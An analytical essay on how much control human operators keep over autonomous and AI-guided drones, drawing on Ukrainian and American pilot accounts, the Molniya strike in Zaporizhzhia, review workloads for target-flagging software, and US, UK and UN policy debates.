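Those who want to leave the final judgement to a person assume that the person will use it. In November 2026, The Kyiv Independent's *'You try not to look at the face'* reported interviews with six former drone pilots about killing Russian soldiers. Dmytro Havinskyi, a father of three who flew small Mavic quadcopters until 2023, made it a rule never to look at a soldier's face, because it could stay with him for life. He avoided part of the picture so that he could go on, whereas Chapa's Reaper crews had looked harder.

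Near Bakhmut in 2023, Havinskyi was ordered to kill a Russian soldier who seemed to have a serious leg wound and was trying to crawl behind cover. "Finishing off the wounded, that's not right," he said, but he dropped a second grenade. The law of war protects soldiers who are out of the fight, though it can be hard to tell from a screen whether a wounded man is. Software trained to recognise infantry would not check for this. Human control made mercy possible here, but Havinskyi followed the order despite his misgivings.

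Others had fewer doubts. Yehor, a former drone company commander in the Azov Brigade, said his ability to see Russian soldiers as human had fallen "to zero" after his best friend died beside him. Mariia, call sign "Vozhata", called killing them "a joy", compared it to scoring points in a video game, and thought the excitement protected her psychologically. Campo's American crews had rejected the video game comparison, but they were not defending their own towns, which may explain some of the difference.

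None of this shows what the pilots think of autonomy. A pilot who feels nothing may not mind letting software finish an attack, while one who enjoys it may not want to hand it over. Terminal guidance could also spare pilots like Havinskyi the last seconds of video, since they would no longer need to watch to steer. That relief might be small, given Campo's finding on video quality.

### What the speakers have at stake

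Khartia gets its Bumblebees from Schmidt's operation, whose technicians answer the brigade's messages and act on its suggestions. Serhii may be right that the drone is the best of the 15 he tested, but a unit hoping for the next version has little reason to criticise the current one in public. Many Ukrainian units also raise money from donors, and describing a spectacular hit helps them do that more than describing three drones that missed. Michael could have a motive for his doubts too, since he leads people whose hard-won skill the software is supposed to replace.

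The companies have a more obvious commercial interest. "War's also a business," Bondar told The Kyiv Independent, and she suspected that much of the talk about AI was marketing. Statements that go against the speaker's interest are therefore stronger evidence than the success rates. Euromaidan Press reported that Oleksii Babenko, who runs the drone maker Vyriy Drone, admitted that "machine vision isn't developing as fast as we'd expected". Nazar Bigun, a co-founder of NORDA, said of the technology, "I think we created the monster."

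Secrecy makes these accounts hard to check. Ukrainian security rules let reporters identify soldiers only by first name or call sign, and The Fourth Law asked NPR to conceal where it tests its drones and who works there. Censorship can hide weapons' failures as well as their successes. Ukraine's official position is that a human must make any decision to strike, so a serving soldier who says the same may be giving his own opinion or repeating the official one. The officer who complained about missed tanks spoke anonymously, which let him be frank but makes his account hard to confirm.

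None of these articles quotes a Russian drone operator on machine targeting, though a search of Russian-language sources might find some who have discussed it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russian developers say their Tyuvik attack drone can strike by itself after an operator has chosen the target. Aleksandr Lyubimov, who organises combat-drone exhibitions in Russia, examined the Bumblebee and warned that there were no effective countermeasures. He was assessing an enemy weapon and did not say how much of an attack Russian pilots would want to leave to their own drones.

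## Strikes in which software chose the target

On the evening of 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian drone shaped like an aeroplane, dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. That night the regional authorities counted two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy, according to the Ukrainian site RegioNews. The deaths are well established, but the claim that software picked the aim point comes from Ukrainian officials and drone experts, who presented their evidence to The New York Times.

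### The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation. The Molniya drones carried cameras but no antennas, so an operator could not send them commands. About six flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. Investigators found the Nvidia Jetson Orin inside the drones, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software in flight.

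The Russians had not encrypted the computer, so the experts could read its contents. They found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course. They also found code that they said showed which kinds of object the software could recognise and attack. They concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to this petrol station, where the software searched for a target, probably the propane tanks.

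The missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without one could follow a programmed route. The terrain pictures would also help with that. The case that software chose the target therefore depends on the code, which Meduza knows only from the experts' description. Even the code can't show what the drone did in its last dive, only what it was able to do. A log of the objects the software detected, and the one it picked, would be much stronger evidence, but neither outlet mentions one.

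Reporters saw two other Molniyas that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed that the computer the reporters photographed was its product. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

Some of the evidence predates the attack. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, had already described a Molniya with only a camera and a computer. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reported that interceptors had shot down such drones near the city in late June. The article reads partly as an advertisement for the interceptors, but it came out on 8 July, weeks before the newspaper's investigation, so it wasn't repeating those findings.

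It is very likely that nobody steered the drone, and fairly likely that its software could pick out an object to attack. It is less certain that the software did so on 6 July, especially since the drone hit a wall. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukrainian drones, said that if the findings hold, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

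Accounts also differ on what the software was meant to detect. Meduza gives propane tanks as an example, while the Ukrainian site Censor.net mentions petrol stations. In October a specialist in drone autonomy told LB.ua that these drones hit civilians because the Russians have trained them to hit any moving object. Propane tanks don't move, so he may have meant other drones. Software that detects movement, unlike software that detects propane tanks, might aim at a person at the pumps.

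*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) overstates the drone's autonomy in its headline, because people chose the petrol station. If they selected that station as the target and the software only chose where to hit it, the drone could count as semi-autonomous under the American definition. If they set an area and left the software to attack any propane tank it found there, the drone was an autonomous weapon. To tell which, we would need to know whether it would have attacked a tank it saw in the yard next door.

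In either case, the operators had no further part after launch. They chose a place where people come and go all day and sent a drone that could not show them who was there when it arrived. A Reaper crew can still abort an attack after firing, but these operators could not because they had no link to the drone.

A pilot might also have killed the three people, either by following orders to hit a petrol station or by missing the target. Later that week, another Russian drone hit a petrol station in the city and killed one person, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, which did not report how the drone found its target. People decided to send drones to petrol stations, and better recognition software would not have changed that decision.

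### The V2U

A year earlier, Ukraine's defence intelligence service had made a broader claim about another Russian drone, the V2U, then in use on the Sumy front. It said the drone had the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The V2U carries up to 3.5 kilograms and cruises at 60 kilometres an hour for up to an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. It has the same type of Nvidia computer as the Molniya.

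The first V2Us also had a two-way link over the mobile phone network, so an operator might have been able to watch an attack or approve it. Beskrestnov believed Russia was using the drone to train its software, and a link that sent back video would have helped with that. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame writes in Salon that by late 2025 the Ukrainians were recovering V2Us without communications equipment. These later finds are better evidence of autonomy than the drones that prompted the original announcement.

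CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. It cites the drone's missing radio equipment and its behaviour, including independent target selection and groups that seem to coordinate through visual markings. However, an observer who sees a drone turn towards a lorry cannot tell whether the software found the lorry by itself or an operator had given it the location. The drone's Nvidia computer is weak evidence on its own, since Nvidia sells it to students and start-ups for all sorts of uses. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds that the drone could detect and attack Ukrainian forces only if the Russians had trained its software well.

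In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War described what appears to be the same drone and cited reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day in groups of two to six. At that rate Russia would launch 900 to 1,500 a month, enough to provide a useful record of what the software attacks if anyone could collect it. CSIS also refers to civilian casualties. If any of those civilians died before July 2026, the Zaporizhzhia attack was not the first of its kind.

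Operators who launch a V2U without a link have to judge the whole search area in advance. At 60 kilometres an hour, the drone needs half an hour to reach an area 30 kilometres away. By then an army position could be empty, or an ambulance could have arrived to collect the wounded. A pilot would see the ambulance on the screen, but the V2U's operators would have to rely on the software to recognise it and not strike it.

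### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told The New York Times in July 2026 that a Ukrainian drone with no radio link to a pilot had chosen its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to Digital Trends, he said such drones had attacked fuel storage and military equipment without killing any civilians. Ukraine had not mass-produced them.

Fedorov had reasons to make the tests sound successful. President Zelensky had just dismissed him, and he was defending his record and his view that "robots and drones should fight wherever possible", as quoted in Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*. But his basic claim is more believable because it was an awkward admission, given Ukraine's official position that a human must decide on every strike.

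His assurance about civilians is harder to accept without more evidence. A drone with no link can't send back a picture of what it hit, so Ukraine would have needed satellite images, a second drone or someone on the ground to find out. Fuel depots also have workers who could be hurt. Meduza found no reports of deaths from these attacks, but outsiders can't easily check what happens in occupied Crimea.

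A fuel depot is an easy test for such software because storage tanks are large, stay in one place and look much the same from week to week. Operators could have hit one by entering its coordinates. Target selection would help more against vehicles that had moved since the last satellite picture. Success against storage tanks would be little evidence of how well the software finds vehicles, and even less of how it treats people.

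According to an older claim, Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut without human control. McAuliffe notes reports that the Ukrainians had preprogrammed those drones, so their software may not have selected anyone.

### Octopus and the supervisor

People supervise the Octopus interceptor as it defends against incoming drones, but they don't approve each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass attack, waiting for a person to approve each shot could lead to more deaths than letting the machine fire within fractions of a second under rules set in advance. It compares this to the American category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which allows such defence when time is short.

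On this description, a supervisor could seldom stop a particular interception, because a person can barely react within a fraction of a second, let alone work out that the machine has picked the wrong aircraft. The supervisor's main decisions come earlier, such as when to switch the system on, where it may search for targets and which friendly drones must stay away. After a mistake, the supervisor can switch the system off to prevent another.

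An error would often destroy only a Ukrainian drone. It could do much more harm if the interceptor attacked a helicopter with people on board or if wreckage fell on a street, but letting a Russian drone through can also kill people. A commander would need to know how often each of these happens, but The Cipher Brief's opinion piece gives no numbers for Octopus.

The Cipher Brief's description of an Octopus interception also conflicts with McAuliffe's account of Ukrainian rules. She writes that the defence ministry requires people to verify targets in the "final stages of interception". Either Ukraine makes an exception for defence against drones, or people do more in these interceptions than The Cipher Brief describes.

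### Avengers and the reviewers

Avengers is the recognition software in Vezha, a video-analysis tool in Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system. It does not fire at anything. Vezha helps people find targets in the video and pass them to units that can attack. The Cipher Brief gives a figure of 12,000 flags a week, or one every 50 seconds. At that rate, 20 reviewers who were always on duty and shared the work equally would have about 17 minutes for each flag.

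Seventeen minutes sounds ample, but the average assumes that flags arrive evenly. Suppose a tenth of the week's total, or 1,200 flags, comes in during a two-hour assault:

| Reviewers on duty | Staff needed, at 40 hours a week each | Average time per flag | Time per flag during the assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 4 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 20 | 84 | 17 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 210 | 42 minutes | 5 minutes |

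If a proper check takes five minutes, 20 reviewers can complete 480 checks in those two hours, leaving 720 flags waiting. Clearing the queue would take them about another four hours, even if flags returned to their normal rate. By then many of the vehicles would have moved. The reviewers could work through the queue and lose targets, or they could approve flags without a proper check, which is when automation bias becomes dangerous.

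These staffing numbers are invented, because The Cipher Brief does not report how many people check the flags. The 12,000 is a maximum, and it may count the same tank several times if several drones film it. Some flags may only put a vehicle on a map, while others lead to an attack within minutes. A reviewer could reasonably glance at the first kind but should check the second much more carefully.

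Someone checking a list may also see less than someone watching the scene. Captain Shaun's crew had been watching the scene themselves when they realised that two suspected bombers were children. An Avengers reviewer may get a marked vehicle with little of what happened before. Ukrainian officials say that Avengers filters and does not replace human judgement, but reviewers can't judge the vehicles that the software misses because they never see them.

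### Errors and overrides

The published accounts give no error rates for any of these systems, and no counts of how often people overrule the software. The specialist who spoke to LB.ua claimed, without giving figures, that good detection software recognises objects much better than people do. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces had complained, also without figures, that detection software missed tanks that pilots could see.

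An override rate would be hard to interpret by itself. If reviewers rejected 1 percent of flags, the software might be excellent or the reviewers might hardly be looking. Suppose 600 of 12,000 flags, or 5 percent, were wrong. Reviewers who rejected 1 percent would have rejected 120 flags, so at least 480 wrong ones would have got through. Ukraine could estimate how many got through only by having someone recheck a sample with better information.

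It is unclear how many weapons in use can choose their own targets. LB.ua's interviewee, citing Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology platform, said the use of drones with autonomy had risen tenfold in six months. That figure could include any drone with terminal guidance.

The wreckage is a biased sample as well. Investigators learn most from drones that fail to explode, since a successful attack tends to destroy the computer along with the target. Video can reveal some mistakes. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The people who launch a Molniya without an antenna get no video unless another drone is filming, so they have little evidence for deciding whether to trust the next one.

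## The rules and arguments on who must decide to kill

The United States does not require a person to approve every attack by an autonomous weapon. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that such weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not guarantee the pilot the final say. An officer who sends a radar-hunting drone into an area with no civilian radars has arguably exercised that judgment before launch, even if nobody checks the target after launch.

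### The American rules

Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement changes with the setting. They had a point, since a gun that protects a ship from missiles has seconds to work, while a drone crew may follow a man through a town for hours. But a vague standard is little help to operators who think they have too little control, because a pilot who gets ten seconds to check a target can't point to a line in the directive that entitles her to thirty.

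The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons either, but it requires them to go through a review. Just Security inferred in July 2026 that the United States was not authorising any for offensive use, although the Pentagon had not said so directly.

It is unclear whether the 2023 directive is still in force. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews after that, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Two weeks after the deadline passed on 3 September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still described the 2023 directive as current. A news search in early December found no report of a new edition. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have updated the directive without announcing it.

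The Pentagon has made such a change before. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The new doctrine says that humans initiate actions in today's systems, but that in future ones "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, but also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That can be true alongside the doctrine, since the Pentagon was describing its present systems and the doctrine describes future ones. If those future systems include armed drones, their crews would no longer approve attacks but would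 watch for ones they should stop.

Congress may write more detailed rules. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would make weapons designers provide for human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and a fail-safe for manual control. The bill would also require adequate monitoring data for controllers and records of how the system selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). These requirements come closer than the directive to what Capt. Kristi at Creech wanted, but none of those reported guarantees the operator enough time to use the data or controls.

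The same draft, which is not binding unless Congress passes it, urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that they work against an enemy who adapts. In the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more such weapons. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to plan an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. By 2 December the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the Pentagon doesn't define "appropriate" before the new command has its weapons,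 the speed of those weapons may determine what the word means in practice.

### The debates in London and Geneva

In mid-2026, British officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Around the same time, the armed forces minister, Al Carns, said that Britain needed to be able to take the human out of the loop when necessary, according to a summary of a Guardian article by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg.

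Britain's written policy may already allow this. It calls for human involvement, appropriate to the context, in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepts that people can exercise control by setting a system's operating limits. Under this wording, an officer who chose an area, a period and a type of target could count as involved without seeing what the weapon hit. So the dispute is partly about whether to change what British forces do under the policy.

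The official's argument about adversaries is a reason to expect fast enemy weapons and therefore to want fast defences. It isn't evidence that a British machine would identify people correctly, and mistakes are no less harmful to civilians if an enemy is indifferent to making them.

The UN talks in Geneva ended early on 21 November without a decision to negotiate a treaty. They took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that covers mines and blinding lasers. Midway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Under the convention's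 consensus rule, a single country can block a decision.

The members instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

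Even a binding treaty might not give drone operators the right to approve each strike. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the expert group has moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase is close to the British and American wording, and governments could read it just as flexibly. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that "in", "on" and "out of" the loop are not agreed legal categories.

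A treaty would also be hard to enforce. As Hindustan Times explains, a drone with terminal guidance and one that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in what a person decided before the attack. Investigators could read the software from the Zaporizhzhia attack only because the Russians had not encrypted it, and an army that wanted to hide a forbidden function could easily encrypt its software.

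The existing law of war, including the duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, still applies to autonomous weapons. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. That person then has to take precautions for all the attacks it might make, which is manageable when the targets are radars in a desert and much harder when they are vehicles in a town.

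### What operators know about mistakes

None of these rules specifies how much the opinions of drone operators should count. Operators are worth listening to partly because they know how identification fails. Captain Shaun's crew found that two suspected bombers were children clearing a culvert. An engineer who had never watched such a scene might not think to test software on it.

The usual reply is that operators know only today's machines. This does limit their forecasts, since a pilot who saw recognition software miss a tank in 2025 has little idea what it will miss in 2028. But much of what crews know is about people on the ground, such as that a farmer may carry a rifle or that a child with a stick can look like a man with a tool. Better software doesn't change these facts, though it may become able to handle them.

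Operators also often never learn about their own errors, so they can describe kinds of mistake better than they can estimate how common each kind is. An air force could use this knowledge by having experienced crews choose difficult recordings with known outcomes, then testing the software and crews who hadn't seen the recordings on them. The results would be more informative than how confident the crews or the software were.

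Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, bases his case for human judgement on his own error. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he describes a 27-hour firefight in the mountains in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

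He was a ground leader, not a drone pilot. The incident also doesn't show that people judge better than machines, because everyone involved was human, and they agreed with one another and were wrong. Ramos accepts that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision.

Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work in the sky and on the open ocean, where there are few objects. He considers a wartime street harder, because civilians move unpredictably, rubble hides things and the enemy tries to look like everyone else. A person at a window could be hanging out washing or getting ready to shoot. Ramos thinks more data and computing power won't solve this, because the machine compares patterns without understanding what people intend.

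Sir David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, used to hold a similar view. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission which concluded that nobody could yet program autonomous weapons to follow the Geneva Conventions in ground operations. The commission wanted Britain to lead a campaign for an international ban, according to News Sniffer's *UK should campaign for international ban on autonomous killer drones*, an archived news report.

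Omand has since changed his mind about both the technology and the ban. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay based on a talk he gave in June 2026, he says that recent AI has made it possible in principle to train a weapon to act within moral limits, and he no longer sees a realistic prospect of a treaty. A human operator already asks whether a target is legitimate, how certain the identification is, how many civilians may die and whether there is time to wait. Omand regards these as trade-offs, so he thinks commanders could give each consideration a weight and let the machine apply the weights while a human supervises "on the loop". He doesn't claim that the machine would be a moral agent.

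In a simplified example, a commander assigns a value of 10 to destroying an army lorry and a harm of 5 to each civilian death. The software detects a lorry with two people in it and estimates a 90 percent chance that it is military. If it isn't, both people are civilians. The expected gain is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the expected harm is 0.1 × 2 × 5 = 1, so the software attacks.

But suppose only 40 percent of the lorries that look like this one on this road are military. The expected gain is then 4 and the expected loss is 6, so the software should not have fired. The error is in the software's 90 percent estimate, and a record of the commander's weights would not reveal it because they are the same in both cases. Most of the failures that drone crews describe are also mistakes about what is on the screen, not about how to weigh it.

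A high target value could also lead the machine to attack when its certainty is low. If the lorry were worth 50, 40 percent certainty would be enough, since 20 is still more than 6. The law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters as well as to weigh the harm, so designers would probably need a minimum level of certainty that applied whatever the target's military value. Someone would have to choose that level, and the machine would still have to estimate its own certainty correctly.

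Omand expects a system like this to make fewer errors than people under pressure, but his essay includes no test results. He says he changed his views partly because of generative AI, which produces text and images, but a cheap attack drone may carry only software that recognises one class of object. Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, rejects the idea as absurd and dangerous. According to Vesti.bg, he argues that AI processes data and can't judge whether a death is proportionate to a military advantage.

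Ramos and Omand reach different conclusions, but both consider the sea an easier setting than a city, and Omand's clearest example is a warship with seconds to respond to a swarm of drones. They disagree mainly about ground attacks near civilians, which is where many drone crews work. If Ramos is right that software's limits are structural, it should continue to fail on deceptive street scenes however much its makers train it. Software should catch up with experienced crews if Omand is right, but neither writer describes a test in which both judge the same recordings.

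### Who answers for a strike

Crews also have a claim based on fairness. Kristi expected to have her name on a strike, and it seems wrong to hold people responsible for something they couldn't control. Omand would move responsibility to the commander who set the weights, and the targeting doctrine of April 2026 also makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks.

Hepworth and colleagues go further and deny that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap", where nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm. They argue that there is always a chain of human decisions, because people design the weapon, approve it, set its task and decide to deploy it.

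Tracing the chain of decisions behind a strike may still not identify anyone at fault. Suppose a company tests its software on clear roads, a commander sends the drone over snow, an operator launches it, and the drone hits a bus. The commander is to blame if the company warned about snow, and the company is to blame if it knew of the problem and kept quiet. But if nobody could reasonably have known, it may be that no one in the chain acted badly. A government could still promise to compensate the victims in every case, which would be worthwhile but would not settle who deserves punishment.

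In practice the blame may also fall on whoever is easiest to identify. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September that an "approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued, Oliverio reports, that the person making the final decision often lacks the time, the information or the ability to challenge the machine. A reviewer who approves flags without checking them, as in the example of the two reviewers, is formally responsible but has almost no control. The Senate draft refers to the "ultimate human responsibility" of commanders and operators together but doesn't specify how they would share it.

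A log of what the software displayed, the confidence level it reported and how long the operator had to look would show whether the operator had a real choice. Omand is right that a decision made in three seconds under fire is very hard to reconstruct without such a log. But the log would have to cover the operator's working conditions as well as the commander's weights, because otherwise an operator given a hopeless task could look careless.

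Moving responsibility up the chain of command also weakens only the argument from fairness. A family in a wrongly identified car is no safer if a general answers for the strike instead of a captain. They need someone who can notice the mistake and stop the attack. That is a reason to give an operator control even if the law never blames her.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They define meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system's actions and the ability to intervene. Their alternative comes from mission command, a practice with Prussian roots in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and lets subordinates decide how to do it. An autonomous weapon would act as such a subordinate within its commander's intent.

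Control through orders given beforehand suits a war in which jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, because the orders still hold when the connection fails. Hepworth and colleagues also find it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then limit them so that a person can control everything they do. Terminal guidance is a counterexample, since Ukrainian pilots benefit greatly from autonomous steering while still choosing the target themselves.

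The comparison with a human subordinate has a more serious weakness, and Hepworth and colleagues supply some of the evidence. Their table of the principles of mission command, which draws on earlier work, marks competence and accepting risk as applicable to machines. Understanding, the commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative apply only in part. Mutual trust does not apply at all, since a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine cannot have confidence in the commander.

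A lieutenant ordered to stop enemy vehicles on a road will let an ambulance through without being told, and will radio for advice if a column of refugees appears. The commander can rely on this because they have trained together and the lieutenant knows the order's purpose. A machine will spare the ambulance only if someone has thought of ambulances and the software recognises this one. Hepworth and colleagues accept that complex surroundings increase the risk of misinterpretation, so their model works best for narrow tasks in places where few surprises are likely.

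Giving the decision to a machine also changes whose judgement counts. Mission command gives discretion to the person nearest the fight, who can see what the commander can't. If a machine takes that person's place, the crew loses its discretion, and the commander loses a subordinate who could report that the order no longer makes sense.

### Witnesses with something to lose

Pilots have jobs and status to protect, so some people discount what they say. Those interests are a fair reason to check pilots' claims, but the claims can still be right. If a crew says that software can't tell a farmer from a fighter, an independent tester can check, and the crew's motives hardly matter. Motives matter more when a pilot makes a claim that nobody can test, such as that no machine will ever have the right instincts.

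Pilots' interests also differ. A Reaper pilot may fear losing her career to software, while an FPV pilot hunted by Russian drones has good reason to want a machine that lets him work from farther away. Byrnes argued in *Nightfall* that machines would outfly human fighter pilots, although he belonged to an air force in which pilots have the highest status. Ramos had nothing obvious to gain from publishing his mistake, which makes his account of it more believable but doesn't make him better at predicting what AI will be able to do.

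The advocates of autonomy have interests too. According to Vesti.bg, Omand has held senior posts in defence companies and advises an investment firm that backs cyber-security businesses. Officers who propose an Autonomous Warfare Command may hope it will bring them budgets and promotions. A reader who doubts the pilots' views because of self-interest should doubt the advocates' views for the same reason, and would then have to judge both by the evidence.

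Operators can't speak for everyone with a stake in the decision. An arrangement that relieves a crew of blame and stress could satisfy the crew while making strikes more dangerous for the people below. Civilians who live under drones would probably care less about who decides than about how often the decision is wrong and whether anyone can correct it.

### Three roles and three demands

The crews' reasons suggest a practical test for the human role in a strike. Kristi wanted an "input" she could use when something went wrong, the time to give a strike her full attention, and knowledge of what was being done in her name. In other crews' accounts, refusing or delaying a strike depended on the same three things. The three roles a human can have in a strike meet these demands to different extents.

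| Role | Able to intervene | Time to attend | Knows what is done in their name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each strike | Yes, by withholding approval | Only if targets arrive slowly enough | Yes, if they examine the target and not just the software's label |
| Supervises with a veto | Only while the link works and the warning is long enough | Depends on how many weapons they watch | Only for the attacks they notice |
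| Sets limits beforehand | Before launch, and later only if they can recall the weapon | Plenty, but before there is a target to look at | The type of target, area and period, but not the actual target |

Approving each strike is the only role that can meet all three demands, and it does so only if the operator has a working link, enough time and some information that doesn't come from the software. Approval also doesn't guarantee control after release, as Lipa's strike on the warehouse showed.

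Even with a perfect link to the drones, a supervisor with a veto may not have time to use it. Suppose she watches six drones, and each will find one target at a random moment in the next ten minutes. A drone gives 20 seconds' warning before it attacks, and a proper check takes 15 seconds. If two warnings come less than ten seconds apart, she can't finish both checks before the second drone attacks, even though all six checks would take only 90 seconds in total.

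The chance that no two of the six warnings come that close together is (1 − 5 × 10/600)⁶, or about 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one drone attacks something she has not properly checked. In a real battle the warnings would probably bunch together more, because several drones would reach the same enemy position at once.

Under an approval rule, the second drone would have waited, and the target might have escaped. If the target is an incoming missile, that delay could be fatal. A designer could make a veto system less risky by having each drone hold its attack while the supervisor is busy with another. The waiting drones would then be under an approval rule, and an air force could keep the faster veto rule for targets that are about to kill someone.

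Setting limits beforehand gives people the most time to think. A commander can consult a lawyer, look at maps and ask crews what usually goes wrong in that kind of place, none of which is possible in 20 seconds. Omand's weights and much of meaningful human command involve setting limits this way. But the operator is thinking about a situation that doesn't exist yet. One of Omand's settings is the expected share of civilians near the target, which could be badly wrong once a market opens.

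The narrower the limits, the better this role meets the demand for knowledge. An operator can picture "any radar on this hill for the next 20 minutes", but "any military vehicle in this district until tomorrow" covers hundreds of possible attacks, some of which she would refuse if she saw them. Even with a limit as narrow as the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, an operator can't tell from the limit who will be standing there.

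An air force can combine the roles, as Byrnes suggested when he divided an engagement into phases. Commanders could set limits for every mission, give a supervisor a veto over attacks on incoming drones and require approval for any attack that might kill a person. Most strikes on vehicles and buildings would need that approval, so the machine would save less time than its makers promise. The air force would also need a rule for when the link fails. Crews who wanted to keep control of the decision would have to accept that the drone would then break off the attack and sometimes lose the target.

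To know what was done, an operator must also find out afterwards what the weapon hit. The target-selection records in the Senate draft would show what the software had identified as its target, but not the result of the strike.
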